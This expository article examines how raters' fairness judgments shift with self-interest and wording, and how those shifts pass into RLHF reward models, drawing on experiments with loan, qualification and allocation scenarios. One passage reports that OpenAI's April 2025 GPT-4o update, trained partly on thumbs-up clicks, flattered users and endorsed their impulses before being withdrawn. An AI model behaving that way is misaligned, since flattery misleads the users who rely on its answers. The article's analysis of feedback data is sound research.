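# Unstable fairness judgments and their effect on human feedback data

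## What a fairness judgment is and how it becomes training data

A lay fairness judgment is a judgment by someone without specialist training about whether a decision, rule or system is fair. Psychologists and legal scholars have collected these judgments for decades. Computer scientists began collecting them when banks, courts and employers started using algorithms in decisions about people. Companies that build AI systems now collect them too, often without using the word "fair". They pay people, called raters, to choose the better of two replies from a language model (a program trained to predict and produce text), and they record the choices as data. Some of those replies concern who deserves what.

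The same decision can look fair or unfair depending on whether the rater gains from it and how it is described in the question, and sometimes the answer changes for no reason anyone can identify. A company that trains a model on such answers also trains it on this variation. How much this matters depends on what the raters thought they were judging, what happens to their answers after they submit them, and what "unstable" means, since people use the word for quite different things.

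### The questions in a fairness study

In one common task, a rater reads a short case and scores its fairness. For example, a bank runs loan applications through a program, the program refuses Ana, and the rater scores how fair the bank's way of deciding was on a scale from 1 to 7. Other studies ask the rater to choose between allocations. A lender might have $50,000 and two applicants, and the rater says whether all of it should go to the one with the better repayment record or half to each. Raters may also see two cases side by side, such as two applicants with equal incomes, one of whom missed a payment during an illness, and say whether they deserve the same treatment.

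A score for the bank's way of deciding is about procedure, meaning whether the bank used accurate information, applied one rule to everybody and gave Ana a chance to object. The $50,000 question is about outcomes, or who ends up with what. The two judgments can differ, because a bank that follows a careful procedure can still refuse someone who would have repaid, and sometimes it reaches the right decision by luck despite a sloppy one.

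Both differ from outcome favourability, which is whether the decision is good or bad for the person judging it. An applicant who gets a loan with forged payslips has a favourable but unfair outcome. Raters do not fully separate favourability from fairness. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (Rasel, Amlan and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment that compared five styles of written explanation for an algorithm's decision. The explanations helped people understand the decision, but how fair they found it depended more on whether the outcome was favourable. Psychologists use the term egocentric bias for people's tendency to see what benefits them as fair.

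### Three definitions and one loan

Computer scientists have tried to define fairness with group fairness measures, which are statistics, such as approval or error rates, that a rule must keep equal across groups. A small invented example shows how these measures work and why they conflict.

Suppose 100 people from a group called Blue and 100 from a group called Green apply for the same loan. Sixty of the Blue applicants would repay, as would 40 of the Green applicants. The bank scores everyone with one formula and lends to anyone who scores above 650. It approves 54 of the 60 Blue applicants who would repay and 4 of the 40 who would default, for a total of 58 loans. It approves 36 of the 40 Green applicants who would repay and 6 of the 60 who would default, for a total of 42. To close this gap, the bank raises the cut-off to 665 for Blue applicants and lowers it to 635 for Green applicants.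 Eight Blue applicants, six of whom would have repaid, lose their loans, and eight Green applicants, two of whom will repay, gain loans.

| | Blue, one cut-off | Green, one cut-off | Blue, two cut-offs | Green, two cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants: share approved | 58% | 42% | 50% | 50% |
| Repayers: share refused | 10% | 10% | 20% | 5% |
| Defaulters: share approved | 10% | 10% | 5% | 20% |

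The two cut-offs satisfy *equal approval rates*, also known as demographic parity. The single cut-off satisfies *equal error rates*, meaning that people who would repay are equally likely to be refused in either group, and people who would default are equally likely to be approved. The dispute over COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, was about error rates. Rasel and colleagues recount that the tool had a higher false-positive rate for Black defendants than for white ones.

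No pair of cut-offs would let the bank meet both conditions. If repayers have the same chance of approval in each group, and so do defaulters, then the group with a larger share of repayers will have a higher approval rate. The bank can avoid this only by approving repayers and defaulters at the same rate, which would be no better than choosing applicants at random.

*Individual fairness* instead requires that similar people get similar decisions. Suppose a Blue and a Green applicant both score 645. The bank refuses both under the single cut-off, but lends to only the Green applicant under the two cut-offs. Whether this violates individual fairness depends on what makes two people similar. If the bank's records leave out rent payments, and Green applicants rent more often, then a Green applicant with 645 may be a better risk than a Blue one with the same score.

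A rater who gives the second rule 2 out of 7 may dislike the unequal errors or the different cut-offs, or may simply be Blue. A researcher cannot tell which from the number alone.

### From a click to a trained model

Suppose a user tells a language model that a bank refused them a loan because of their postcode, and asks whether this was fair. The model produces two replies. Reply A calls the decision unfair and explains how to complain, while reply B calls it reasonable and explains why lenders look at postcodes. A rater reads both and clicks on A. The rater's lay fairness judgment has now become preference data, which is a record of which of two items a rater chose, or how the rater scored them, for use in training. *About preference tuning for Gemini models*, Google Cloud's guide for developers, shows the simplest form of such a record, which is a prompt with one preferred and one dispreferred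 response.

Before a rater gives a judgment, somebody has decided who will answer, what to tell them, how to word the question, what form the answer can take and how long they have. These choices make up the elicitation design. Answer formats vary widely. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes five-step scales with a tie in the middle, eight-step scales with no tie, single replies scored from 1 to 5, and the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that ordinary users see. Early work at the AI company Anthropic used the eight-step scale, but the developers then reduced the result to a binary signal for training. A rater who slightly preferred reply A and one who thought reply B outrageous would therefore produce the same label. Lambert also notes that the chosen reply need not be good, only better than the alternative shown.

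Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses many such records to change the model. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the simplest version in four steps. First, raters rank outputs by some criterion. Second, where several raters judged the same output, the developers combine their answers, for example by majority. Third, they build a reward model from the results. Fourth, they use the reward model to adjust the language model.

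The reward model is a second model, trained to predict which output raters would prefer. It gives every reply a single number, its reward. The standard recipe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* derives from the Bradley-Terry model, which links choices to scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two replies, and P(A over B) is the probability that a rater picks A. This probability is 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% when A scores one point higher, and about 88% when A scores two points higher. Oakland University's *Reward Model Training Demo* points out that only the difference between the scores matters, so adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction.

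Training uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from known choices. The developers adjust the reward model until the choices raters made become as probable as possible. If A won 30 out of 40 comparisons with B, the formula fits best when A's score is higher than B's by the natural logarithm of 30/10, about 1.1 points. In practice, raters rarely compare the same two replies forty times, so the reward model has to generalise from thousands of different pairs, most of which were judged only once or a few times. It can pick up any pattern in those judgments.

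The next step is reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a loop in which the language model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals are used to rate them, and the model is updated to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. Repeating this many times moves the model towards whatever the reward model scores highly. Direct Preference Optimization is a shorter method that omits the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning, and adjusts the language model on the preference pairs themselves. Coyne stresses that this method still trains on the same human choices.

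### Where human feedback still counts

When developers first trained language models with RLHF, human raters were the only workable source of feedback. Lambert describes how quickly that changed as models improved and synthetic data became cheap. Three substitutes for human raters are relevant here.

When an answer can be checked, a program can do the rater's job. Lambert explains that in mathematics the preferred response can be a correct solution and the rejected one an incorrect solution. The same works for instructions such as starting every sentence with the letter g. In Constitutional AI, an AI system compares or criticises replies using a written set of principles, which produces preference pairs without a person choosing between replies. An AI judge can also mark a reply point by point using a rubric, a list of criteria for a particular task. The publisher Manning, in its summary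 of a chapter on these techniques, says that many leading training pipelines now rely on them, but that they complement human input rather than replace it.

The laboratories' own documents from 2025 and 2026 fit that description. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that crowd workers help improve its models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Anthropic also says that the later training stages aim to make the models behave in line with the values in Claude's constitution, a written statement of principles. Anthropic therefore uses both human choices and written principles, though the card does not give their relative weight.

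Google is more explicit about the data. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists human-preference data among the material for post-training, the stages that follow the initial training on text. It also lists "reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback", where the critic is presumably another model, and reinforcement learning on problem-solving and theorem-proving data. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (July 2026) also lists human-preference data for the whole Gemini 3 Pro family, which by then included Gemini 3.5 Flash.

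Different reward signals can conflict, as OpenAI's account from May 2025 shows. OpenAI wrote that its signals had to capture whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (its written rules for model behaviour), and whether users like them. In April 2025 it had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to an update of its GPT-4o model. The updated model flattered people and endorsed their doubts and impulses, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company's early assessment was that the thumbs data and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept such behaviour in check. The use of preference labels in its later model GPT-6 Astra is less clear. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists user interactions with products such as ChatGPT, data made by vendors and experienced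 professionals, and synthetic data, but has no separate entry for preference labels.

Nobody outside the companies can say how much of the preference data in the latest models comes from humans and how much from AI; Lambert calls the balance unknown. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, think human preferences may become less important as checkable rewards spread, but are still central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation.

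Fairness seems likely to remain something that people judge, or that AI judges assess using written principles, because a program can check whether the bank's approval rates for Blue and Green are equal but not whether they should be. Someone has to supply that judgment, either by clicking or by writing the principle that an AI judge applies.

### What "unstable" can mean

Suppose researchers randomly divide 200 people into two equal groups. One group reads that the bank's program approves 58 of every 100 Blue applicants, and the other reads that it refuses 42 of every 100. The program is called fair by 60% of the first group and 40% of the second. This is a framing effect, a change in judgment caused by describing the same facts differently. Because the groups were divided at random, the researchers can attribute the difference between them to the wording, apart from chance.

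But each person in this invented experiment answered only once, so we can't tell from the averages how many people would switch with the wording. The smallest possible share is 20%, if those people would switch from "fair" to "unfair" and everyone else would give the same answer. It is equally possible that everyone would switch, with the 60% who said "fair" all saying "unfair" under the other wording and the 40% who said "unfair" all saying "fair". The averages would be the same in both cases. The experiment also doesn't show what one person would do on seeing both descriptions, since many would notice that 58 and 42 add up to 100.

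To find out whether raters change their answers, researchers have to ask them the same question more than once. A simple summary is response stability, the share of a rater's answers to a repeated question that match their most frequent answer. Someone who answers fair, fair, unfair, fair, fair has a stability of 80%. But with five yes-or-no answers, stability cannot fall below 60%, and a rater who tossed a coin each time would average about 69%.

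Raters can disagree with each other even when each is perfectly consistent. One rater may always hold that a lender must use a single cut-off, while another always holds that approval rates must match. Each has a stability of 100%, yet they disagree every time they are asked. They may also be interpreting the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater takes to mean informative and another takes to mean emotionally supportive. Similarly, one rater may take "fair" to refer to the procedure and another to the result. Asking the same raters again does not reveal this difference, because each applies their own interpretation consistently. Researchers need other methods, such as interviewing raters about how they understood the word.

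Pooled preference data hides these differences. The 30 wins out of 40 in the earlier example could come from forty people with firm views, thirty on one side and ten on the other. They could also come from one person who was asked forty times and wavered, or from two groups of twenty that saw differently worded instructions. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a lead of 1.1 points in all three cases when fitted to the pooled clicks.

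### Flips, shifts and good reasons to change

A person's answer can change through a random flip, which is equally likely to go either way and is unrelated to the question or the rater, or through a systematic shift, which goes in a predictable direction depending on the wording, the rater's interest or the setting. Suppose 100 raters judge the loan program twice and 40 switch. If 20 move from "fair" to "unfair" and 20 the other way, random flips would explain it. If 35 move to "unfair" and 5 to "fair", something is shifting their judgments toward "unfair". In training, random flips mostly add noise to the scores, while systematic shifts can bias what the reward model learns.

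The changes may reflect different states of mind. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no view on the question but replies out of politeness or because the form requires it. The classic evidence, which Ghafouri and colleagues review, is Converse's 1964 finding that people's answers on several political issues correlated only weakly from one survey to the next. A constructed preference is a judgment that a person forms when asked, from whatever considerations are salient at the time. The same person might weigh hardship after reading about Ana's illness and risk after reading about the bank's losses. Both considerations are real, so the answer carries some information about the rater's values. Ghafouri and colleagues would therefore interpret constructed preferences with caution, but exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight. They accept that picking A over B in 75% of contexts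 can count as a weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. But they object that a model of noisy choice does not by itself distinguish a rater who does this from one who has no view or one who chooses by the order of the replies on the screen.

A changed judgment is not always an error. A rater who calls the bank's refusal to lend to Ana unfair should change that answer on learning that she had hidden three defaults. A rater who calls it fair should likewise change on learning that the bank used postcodes as a stand-in for ethnicity. Stability has no value on its own, since a rater who clicks "fair" on every case without reading scores 100% for response stability. A judgment should stay the same when the only changes are irrelevant to fairness. Often it is clear which changes are irrelevant, such as swapping the order of two replies or replacing "approves 58" with "refuses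 42". Sometimes people disagree about what is relevant. People who think a lender owes something to the poor will count an applicant's poverty as relevant, while people who think lending is only about repayment will not. Before counting changed answers as errors, a researcher has to decide which facts were allowed to change them.

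## Find out what the rater stands to gain or lose

A rater's own gain or loss should not change how fair they judge a decision to be. If it was fair for a bank to refuse Ana a loan, it was fair whether the person judging is Ana, her landlord or a stranger. In experiments, though, people who gain from a decision rate it as fairer than people who lose from it, often by a wide margin.

Psychologists first noticed that self-interest affects fairness judgments when they asked people how to divide rewards. People can reasonably divide rewards by equality, which gives everyone the same share, by equity, which gives more to those who contributed more, or by need, which gives more to those who need more. When people differ in what they contribute, these rules conflict, and each person does better under one than under another. Utz (2024), in *How Gender and Type of Algorithmic Group Discrimination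 Influence Ratings*, recounts Messick and Sentis's 1983 finding that people often prefer the rule that favours them, with bad workers wanting equal rewards and good workers wanting rewards based on performance. In 1992 Thompson and Loewenstein studied the same self-serving readings of fairness in conflicts between people. Bocian, Baryla and Wojciszke (2020), in *Egocentrism shapes moral judgements*, reviewed the research that grew out of this work.

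The bad worker in this example may sincerely believe in equal pay, which is a defensible rule. *Egocentric biases in moral judgments of character and behavior* (Bocian, 2026) reports that both children and adults show egocentric tendencies, and that people often regard their moral evaluations as objective even when self-interest has influenced them. If that is right, telling raters to be impartial may do little, because many of them think they already are.

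### A random pass or fail

Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) ran the experiment closest to a paid rater's situation, reported in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*. They recruited US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and analysed answers from 579 of them. The workers read that the platform was trying out an algorithm, which was fictitious, to decide who earns its Masters qualification, which gives access to exclusive and often better-paid tasks.

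Each worker first read how the organisation had supposedly built the algorithm, and saw its error rates by gender, age and race. In one version the rates were nearly equal, between 6.2% and 6.5% for every group. In the other they differed widely, for example 2.6% for men against 10.7% for women, and 0.7% for white workers against 6.4% for Asian workers. Workers had to answer quiz questions about the description correctly before they could continue. They then predicted whether they would pass and entered their worker ID, supposedly so that the algorithm could look up their record. They were told at random that they had passed (292 workers) or failed (287 workers). Finally they scored six statements, such as "the process described is fair", from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the six into one fairness score.

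Failing lowered that score by 1.03 points (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25). Unequal error rates lowered it by 0.40 points (0.18 to 0.62). Both figures come from one regression, which also takes account of the worker's own prediction. Workers who expected to pass gave scores 0.66 points higher than workers who expected to fail. Adding up the coefficients gives the score that the regression predicts for each kind of worker:

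| | Passed, equal error rates | Passed, unequal error rates | Failed, equal error rates | Failed, unequal error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected to pass | 4.9 | 4.5 | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| Expected to fail | 4.3 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 2.8 |

Among workers who expected to pass, those who passed rated the algorithm with unequal errors 4.5, while those who failed rated the algorithm with equal errors 3.9. If only those who passed had rated the first algorithm and only those who failed had rated the second, a company relying on the ratings would have picked the one with unequal errors.

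The ratio between the two effects is only a rough guide, because Wang and colleagues tried just one set of unequal rates, and wider gaps might have mattered more. They also point out that "error" is ambiguous, because an algorithm can err by passing people who should fail or by failing people who should pass. Some workers may not have known whether a high error rate hurt a group or helped it.

### When failing is evidence

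Part of the 1.03-point drop may be reasonable, because a worker's own result is evidence of how accurate the algorithm is, and an algorithm that makes more mistakes is arguably less fair. Suppose a worker is 90% sure that she deserves the qualification. She thinks the algorithm is equally likely to be good, with 6% of its decisions wrong, or poor, with 30% wrong. A good algorithm would fail her about 15% of the time and a poor one 34% of the time. She should therefore raise her estimate of the chance that the algorithm is poor from 50% to about 70% if she fails, and lower it to about 44% if she passes. Two of the six statements were also about accuracy, since they covered whether the process would make mistakes and whether it would lead to great hiring decisions.

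By the same arithmetic, a worker who is 90% sure that she does *not* deserve the qualification should think better of the algorithm after failing. But among the 153 workers who expected to fail, failing still lowered the score (p = 0.02), and those who expected to fail and did fail gave the lowest scores. These scores seem to reflect dislike of losing more than inference about the algorithm.

But the researchers asked what the algorithm would do, and not what the worker deserved. One woman over 54 wrote that her age and sex put her at a disadvantage with this system, and had expected to fail for that reason. A fail would only have confirmed her suspicion. So the experiment establishes that losing lowers rated fairness, but not how much of the drop is bias and how much is a sensible conclusion from a surprising result. (Chance decided who failed, so the control for expectations mainly makes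 the estimate of that effect more precise. It may slightly understate the effect of unequal error rates, since workers made their predictions after seeing them.)

Anyone who uses such ratings to compare algorithms has a problem in either case. The workers' scores depended on a result that the researchers had drawn at random, so it carried no information about the algorithm.

Failing lowered women's scores by 0.56 points more than men's. It lowered the scores of workers without a bachelor's degree by 1.14 points more than those of workers with a degree above that level, whose scores barely changed, though only 70 workers were in the highly educated group. The description of how the organisation had built and used the algorithm made no clear difference by itself, but it changed how workers responded to unequal error rates. With the other parts of the description at their baseline, unequal error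 rates lowered an algorithm's score by about 1.07 points if an outside company had built it and by only 0.10 if the organisation's own computer scientists had. Publishing details of the algorithm made this penalty 0.49 points larger, perhaps because openness led workers to expect more.

Some of these interactions may be due to chance. The two regressions test 32 interactions, and six pass the usual 5% threshold, where chance alone would produce one or two. The outsourcing result is the strongest. The education result would need to be replicated before anyone used education to choose raters.

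### Gardens, bonuses and seminar topics

The fairness score in the Mechanical Turk experiment mixed statements about the process with statements about its decisions. Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025) measured the two separately in *AI Resource Allocation*. Their 929 participants in Germany went through four scenarios in which an AI system allocated, in turn, work tasks, working-time models, allotment gardens and kindergarten places. In each scenario, they entered their preferences, waited while 40 fictitious people supposedly did the same, and then learned what they had got. Each participant received their preferred option in two randomly chosen scenarios and something else in the other two, so the researchers could compare the same person's judgments after both outcomes.

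Getting their preferred option led participants to rate the outcome 1.44 points fairer on a 5-point scale. They also rated the procedure 0.83 points fairer, although the description of the procedure did not depend on the outcome. The researchers gave some participants no explanation, others a short summary, and others a technical account with a diagram of a neural network, but this made no overall difference to either rating.

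The participants knew they wouldn't really get a garden, and a real stake might have a larger effect. But each person saw both good and bad results and may have guessed what the researchers were testing, which could have exaggerated the difference.

Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Decision Making*, studied a real but small decision. In 39 university courses, 329 students ranked the topics they wanted for a presentation or project and then received one. The same matching algorithm allocated the topics in every course, but students in some courses were told that the lecturer had decided, and students in others that an AI had. Some were also told that the process was fair. Neither piece of information mattered. The Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit a model with an effect and a model without one, was 0.19 for each manipulation, meaning that the data were about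 five times more probable if there was no effect. For the favourability of the topic, it was around 10 to the power of 42, which is extremely strong evidence of an effect.

That enormous number measures the strength of the evidence for an association, not the association's size or cause. After the allocation, the students themselves rated how favourable their topic was, in the same survey as the fairness questions. A student who already thought the process unfair might therefore have marked the topic down as well. The study offers better evidence that simply assuring people that a process was fair did not make them rate it as fairer.

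*For Me or Against Me?* (Choi and Chao, 2024) reports the largest effects, from six experiments with 2,794 people in total. In the first, 177 business students in Asia imagined being an intern in a dispute with another intern over a job offer and credit for a project. In the second, 421 US adults imagined a similar dispute with a colleague over a bonus. Either a human resources manager or an AI system settled the dispute, and the participants rated how fair, unbiased and impartial the decider was. The next table compares these results with the earlier ones. Because the scales differ in length, the last column gives each effect as a share of the range of possible scores.

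| What the person won or lost | What they rated | Effect of the outcome | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work qualification (algorithm) | Process and its decisions | 1.03 of 6 points | 17% |
| Tasks, gardens, places (AI) | Procedure | 0.83 of 4 points | 21% |
| Tasks, gardens, places (AI) | Outcome | 1.44 of 4 points | 36% |
| Credit and job offer (manager) | Decider | 1.84 of 6 points | 31% |
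| Credit and job offer (AI) | Decider | 0.89 of 6 points | 15% |
| Bonus (manager) | Decider | 2.35 of 6 points | 39% |
| Bonus (AI) | Decider | 1.51 of 6 points | 25% |

The third and fourth experiments, with 248 and 638 people, used a harder case, in which the participant had caused a car accident while speeding to cover a colleague's shift and received no penalty, a three-month suspension or the sack. People saw the AI as fairer than the manager only when it sacked them. In the fifth, 218 students took a clicking test, and then either an AI or a research assistant told them all to do five more practice rounds. They too thought the AI was fairer, but nobody received good news, so we can't tell from this experiment what effect good news would have had. In the last experiment, a reminder that AI can be biased reduced the AI's advantage.

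In the car accident case, losing one's job is a harsher result than no penalty, so even a bystander might find it less fair. To isolate the effect of self-interest, an experimenter has to hold the decision fixed and change who gains from it.

*When AI is fairer than humans* (Miazek and Bocian, 2025) reports three experiments in which 1,880 people in the US judged financial decisions that benefited them, harmed them or left them unaffected. In the first two, participants saw an unfair decision-maker as fairer and more moral when the unfair decision benefited them than when it benefited others. In the third, they saw a decision-maker who was unfair in their favour as fairer than one who was fair at their expense. This last result is the most worrying for preference data, because self-interest reversed the order of the scores.

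Miazek and Bocian also found that the bias was weaker when an AI made the decision, which they connect to people liking AI less and seeing less of a mind in it. Choi and Chao likewise measured smaller drops for the AI, mostly because losers judged it less harshly than they judged the manager. The researchers think people regard AI as unemotional and so less likely to hold a grudge or have a favourite. *Thumbs Up or Down* (Yalcin, Lim and colleagues, 2021) reports eleven studies in which customers reacted less positively to good news from an algorithm than from a human, with a smaller difference for bad news. The university study conflicts with all three, since its data were about eleven times more probable if favourability mattered equally for the AI and the lecturer. Perhaps people don't care who chooses something as minor as a seminar topic. Using an algorithm to make the decision does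 not remove the bias, since the drop on Mechanical Turk was a reaction to an algorithm.

### When the loser is a group

In all of these experiments the rater personally won or lost something. Raters more often judge decisions that affect a group they belong to. Utz tested whether the same bias appears in a weaker form in those cases and did not find it.

In Utz's first experiment, 594 people imagined applying for a large loan at a bank that used an algorithm. They saw the percentage of men and of women who were mistakenly given a loan they could not repay. This was about 8% for both sexes in the unbiased version, and 10.8% for men and 6.2% for women in the version favouring men. Participants then scored the statement that the algorithm disadvantages certain groups from 1 to 7. Utz predicted that women would object more than men to the algorithm favouring men, and that the sexes would agree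 about the unbiased one.

| Average agreement that the algorithm disadvantages certain groups | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, unbiased | 4.49 | 5.00 |
| Experiment 1, favouring men | 5.20 | 5.06 |
| Experiment 2, unbiased | 4.20 | 4.65 |
| Experiment 2, favouring men | 5.24 | 5.28 |

Unexpectedly, men and women agreed about the algorithm that favoured men but differed on the unbiased one, which women viewed with more suspicion.

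One obvious explanation is that many participants did not know whom the algorithm favoured, so they could not side with their own interest. In the first experiment, only 47.2% of those who saw an algorithm favouring men identified this correctly, and 28.9% thought it favoured women. The mistake is easy to make because a higher error rate sounds like a disadvantage, and giving people loans they can't repay may well harm them.

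But confusion can't be the only explanation. In the second experiment, with 394 men and women in the analysis, Utz widened the gap to 12.8% for men and 4.2% for women and removed the other figures. Now 76.6% understood whom the algorithm favoured. Among those who did, men scored it 5.48 and women 5.47.

Utz suspects a subtler bias, because men in the first experiment recognised the discrimination but hardly changed their view of whether the algorithm should be allowed to make loan decisions. The evidence for this is weak. In the second experiment, when the algorithm favoured men, men who had understood the figures lowered their rating of its permissibility by 0.64 points, while women who had understood them lowered theirs by only 0.26.

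The Mechanical Turk data also support this. The unequal error rates were much worse for women than for men, but women did not react to them noticeably more than men did. The same women did react more strongly than men to receiving a fail themselves.

One reason a personal result matters so much more is that the stake is larger. The biased loan algorithm in the first experiment lowers a woman's chance of a mistaken loan by only about two percentage points, whereas a worker who fails has certainly lost the qualification. Utz adds that statistics about groups may turn people's attention to society at large. She also points out that the older experiments let people choose between equality and equity, which are both easy to defend, whereas few people can convince themselves that sex discrimination is fair. If she is right, self-interest should have the most influence on questions with several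 defensible answers, which include many of the fairness questions that users ask a language model.

Kim, Lee and Oh (2024), in *Questioning Artificial Intelligence*, combined personal loss with group membership. They asked 604 people in the US, 442 of them white, to think of a friend of another race who was otherwise similar to them. In nine scenarios, an automated system then treated one of the two worse, for example by charging higher interest, recommending lower-paid jobs or flagging more posts for removal. The victim was always the participant for half the sample and always the friend for the other half.

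Participants of colour found the outcome less fair when they were the victim, by about 0.48 points on a 7-point scale. White participants' fairness ratings differed by 0.05 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. White participants were even less inclined to call the outcome questionable when it hurt them than when it hurt their friend, by 0.68 points, and they thought it less likely to happen in everyday life. Simple self-interest doesn't explain this pattern, because it would lead everybody to find the outcome less fair when they were the victim.

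Plausibly, the two groups interpreted the same scenario differently. If a bank charges a Black customer more than a white one, either customer will immediately think of discrimination. If it charges the white customer more, that looks more like an accident. The wording may also have contributed, because the question asked how fair the outcome was "for you", which is an odd thing to ask someone whose friend has been cheated. Race also can't be randomly assigned, so other differences between the groups could play a part.

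Personal outcomes and group membership therefore seem to affect ratings differently. A personal win or loss pushes the rating in a direction you can predict without knowing anything else about the rater. Group membership seems to affect what people suspect is going on, as with the women who distrusted an algorithm with equal error rates. These suspicions can also shift ratings, but not always towards the rater's own group.

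### Spotting a stake in a feedback task

None of these experiments asked anyone to choose between two replies from a language model. What follows is inference from them.

Ordinary users who rate replies about their own disputes have the clearest stake. When Ana asks a model whether the bank treated her unfairly, a yes is a favourable outcome for her, and her thumbs-up may reflect little else. She is in a similar position to the Mechanical Turk worker who has just seen a result. Wang and colleagues warn that any system that uses user feedback to assess fairness has to measure this bias or account for it in its model. The same caution seems right for thumbs-up data like the data OpenAI added to its training signals in April 2025.

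A paid rater reading Ana's question has no loan to lose, but may have some other stake in the answer. A useful test is whether the rater would be better or worse off if the reply's verdict became the general rule. Suppose the prompt asks whether an online platform may reject finished work without paying for it. Nearly every crowdworker has the same interest in the answer, so adding more crowdworkers would not cancel it out. Similarly, a freelance translator has a stake in a reply about whether a publisher may replace translators with software, and a tenant has a stake in a reply about rent rises.

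If the reply concerns the rater's sex, race or age group, the experiments give less reason to expect simple favouritism and more reason to expect different assumptions about the facts. We can't assume from their ages that a 55-year-old and a 25-year-old will rate a reply about age limits in hiring differently; we have to check. The experiments tell us even less about politics, because none of them varied which party won. A verdict on how to draw electoral districts may be a win for the rater's side without giving the rater anything, and that could affect ratings as a personal gain does, as group membership does, or in neither way.

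The studies' weaknesses suggest that it is safer to record a rater's stake by collecting facts before the task, such as whether the rater rents or owns a home, than by asking afterwards whether the verdict was favourable. The rater's judgment may affect that later answer. It also helps to ask who the rater thinks gains from each reply, because in the first loan experiment, more than half the people who read about the algorithm favouring men could not have answered that question correctly.

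A researcher who has these facts can compare raters with opposing interests. Suppose 60 tenants and 40 landlords choose between two replies about a 15% rent rise, where reply A calls it unfair and reply B calls it fair. If 45 of the tenants (75%) and 16 of the landlords (40%) choose A, it wins with 61% overall. That figure depends partly on who signed up for the task, since 40 tenants and 60 landlords choosing in the same proportions would give A 54%.

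The 35-point gap does not prove that anyone is biased, because tenants may know things about sudden rent rises that landlords don't, just as a worker with an excellent record knows something about an algorithm that fails her. Where the task allows it, hiding from raters which side they are on would remove their stake in the outcome while still letting them use what they know.

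## Check how the case is worded and presented

Even raters with no stake in a case rely on the question for their information about it. If two researchers describe the same bank differently, they may get different answers, and how to interpret those answers depends on how the descriptions differed.

Descriptions can differ in three ways. The researchers may present the same facts in different words or pictures, for example by saying that the bank refuses 42 of every 100 Blue applicants rather than that it approves 58. They may label the decision-maker differently, so that a loan officer makes the decision in one version and a program makes the same decision in the other. Or they may add facts, such as that Ana missed her payments because she was ill. Only the first two produce framing effects in the strict sense, since an added fact may give raters a good reason to change their answer.

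Experiments do not always separate changes in presentation from changes in information. In one, changing the display also changed what people could see in the data. In another, the added facts included little that people did not already believe.

### Sentences and scatterplots

van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors*, asked 80 US crowdworkers what information an algorithm should be allowed to use, and analysed the answers of 75. The algorithm predicted loan repayment in one scenario and reoffending in the other. For each of ten predictors, such as age or loan amount, the workers voted to include or exclude it and scored the fairness of including it from 0 to 100. Half of them saw the data as a scatterplot and half read a summary in text. Within each half, some also saw how things had turned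 out, for example which borrowers had repaid.

The text made workers less willing to include some predictors and more willing to include others. In the loan scenario, the regression coefficients imply that text cut the odds of a vote to include age by a little more than half and roughly doubled the odds for loan amount. If a worker had a 50% chance of including either one after seeing a scatterplot, reading the text would change that to about 31% for age and 68% for loan amount. The researchers' headline finding, that text makes people more willing to include predictors, averages these opposite effects. They tested the effect of the display only on votes, although votes and scores were closely related, with an average score of 77 for included predictors and 25 for excluded ones.

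This is almost purely a change of display, but the two versions gave slightly different information. The text summarised the data in three groups, while the scatterplot showed individual points, so only people who saw the plot could see how much the cases varied. Some of them could not read it, and one worker called the graphs "incredibly difficult for me to decipher". Part of the difference may therefore come from what people learned about the data.

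Showing the outcomes, by contrast, gives workers relevant information, since whether older borrowers repay more often affects whether a lender should use age. Showing them made no clear difference overall, though it lowered support for including predictors in the reoffending scenario. The experiment had only 75 people, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. With either display, most workers rejected decoy predictors, such as using body weight to predict loan repayment.

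Changes in how a case is presented can affect a model trained on the resulting labels. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) reports an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned raters to five versions of a form for labelling hate speech and offensive language. The share of texts labelled hateful or offensive differed considerably between versions. The researchers then trained a separate copy of BERT, a language model that can learn to classify text, on the labels from each version, and the copies differed in performance and predictions. The raters were not judging fairness, but the mechanism does not seem specific to hate speech.

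### The name on the decision

Researchers use different terms for automated decision-makers. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021) lists studies that told participants about "a computer program", "a well-trained algorithm" or a computer capable of artificial intelligence, and proposes that the choice of term affects how people evaluate the system. If it does, some disagreements between studies may be due to the terms they used.

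Switching the label from a machine to a person is a bigger change. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, showed 179 US workers on Mechanical Turk ten loan applicants, each with a prediction of whether the applicant would repay, and then revealed whether each had repaid. Some workers read that a credit analyst had made the predictions, and others read that a statistical model had made the same predictions. Four of the ten predictions were wrong, each giving a low chance of repayment to someone who did repay. For half the workers, these errors affected two men and two women, and for the other half, they affected four women.

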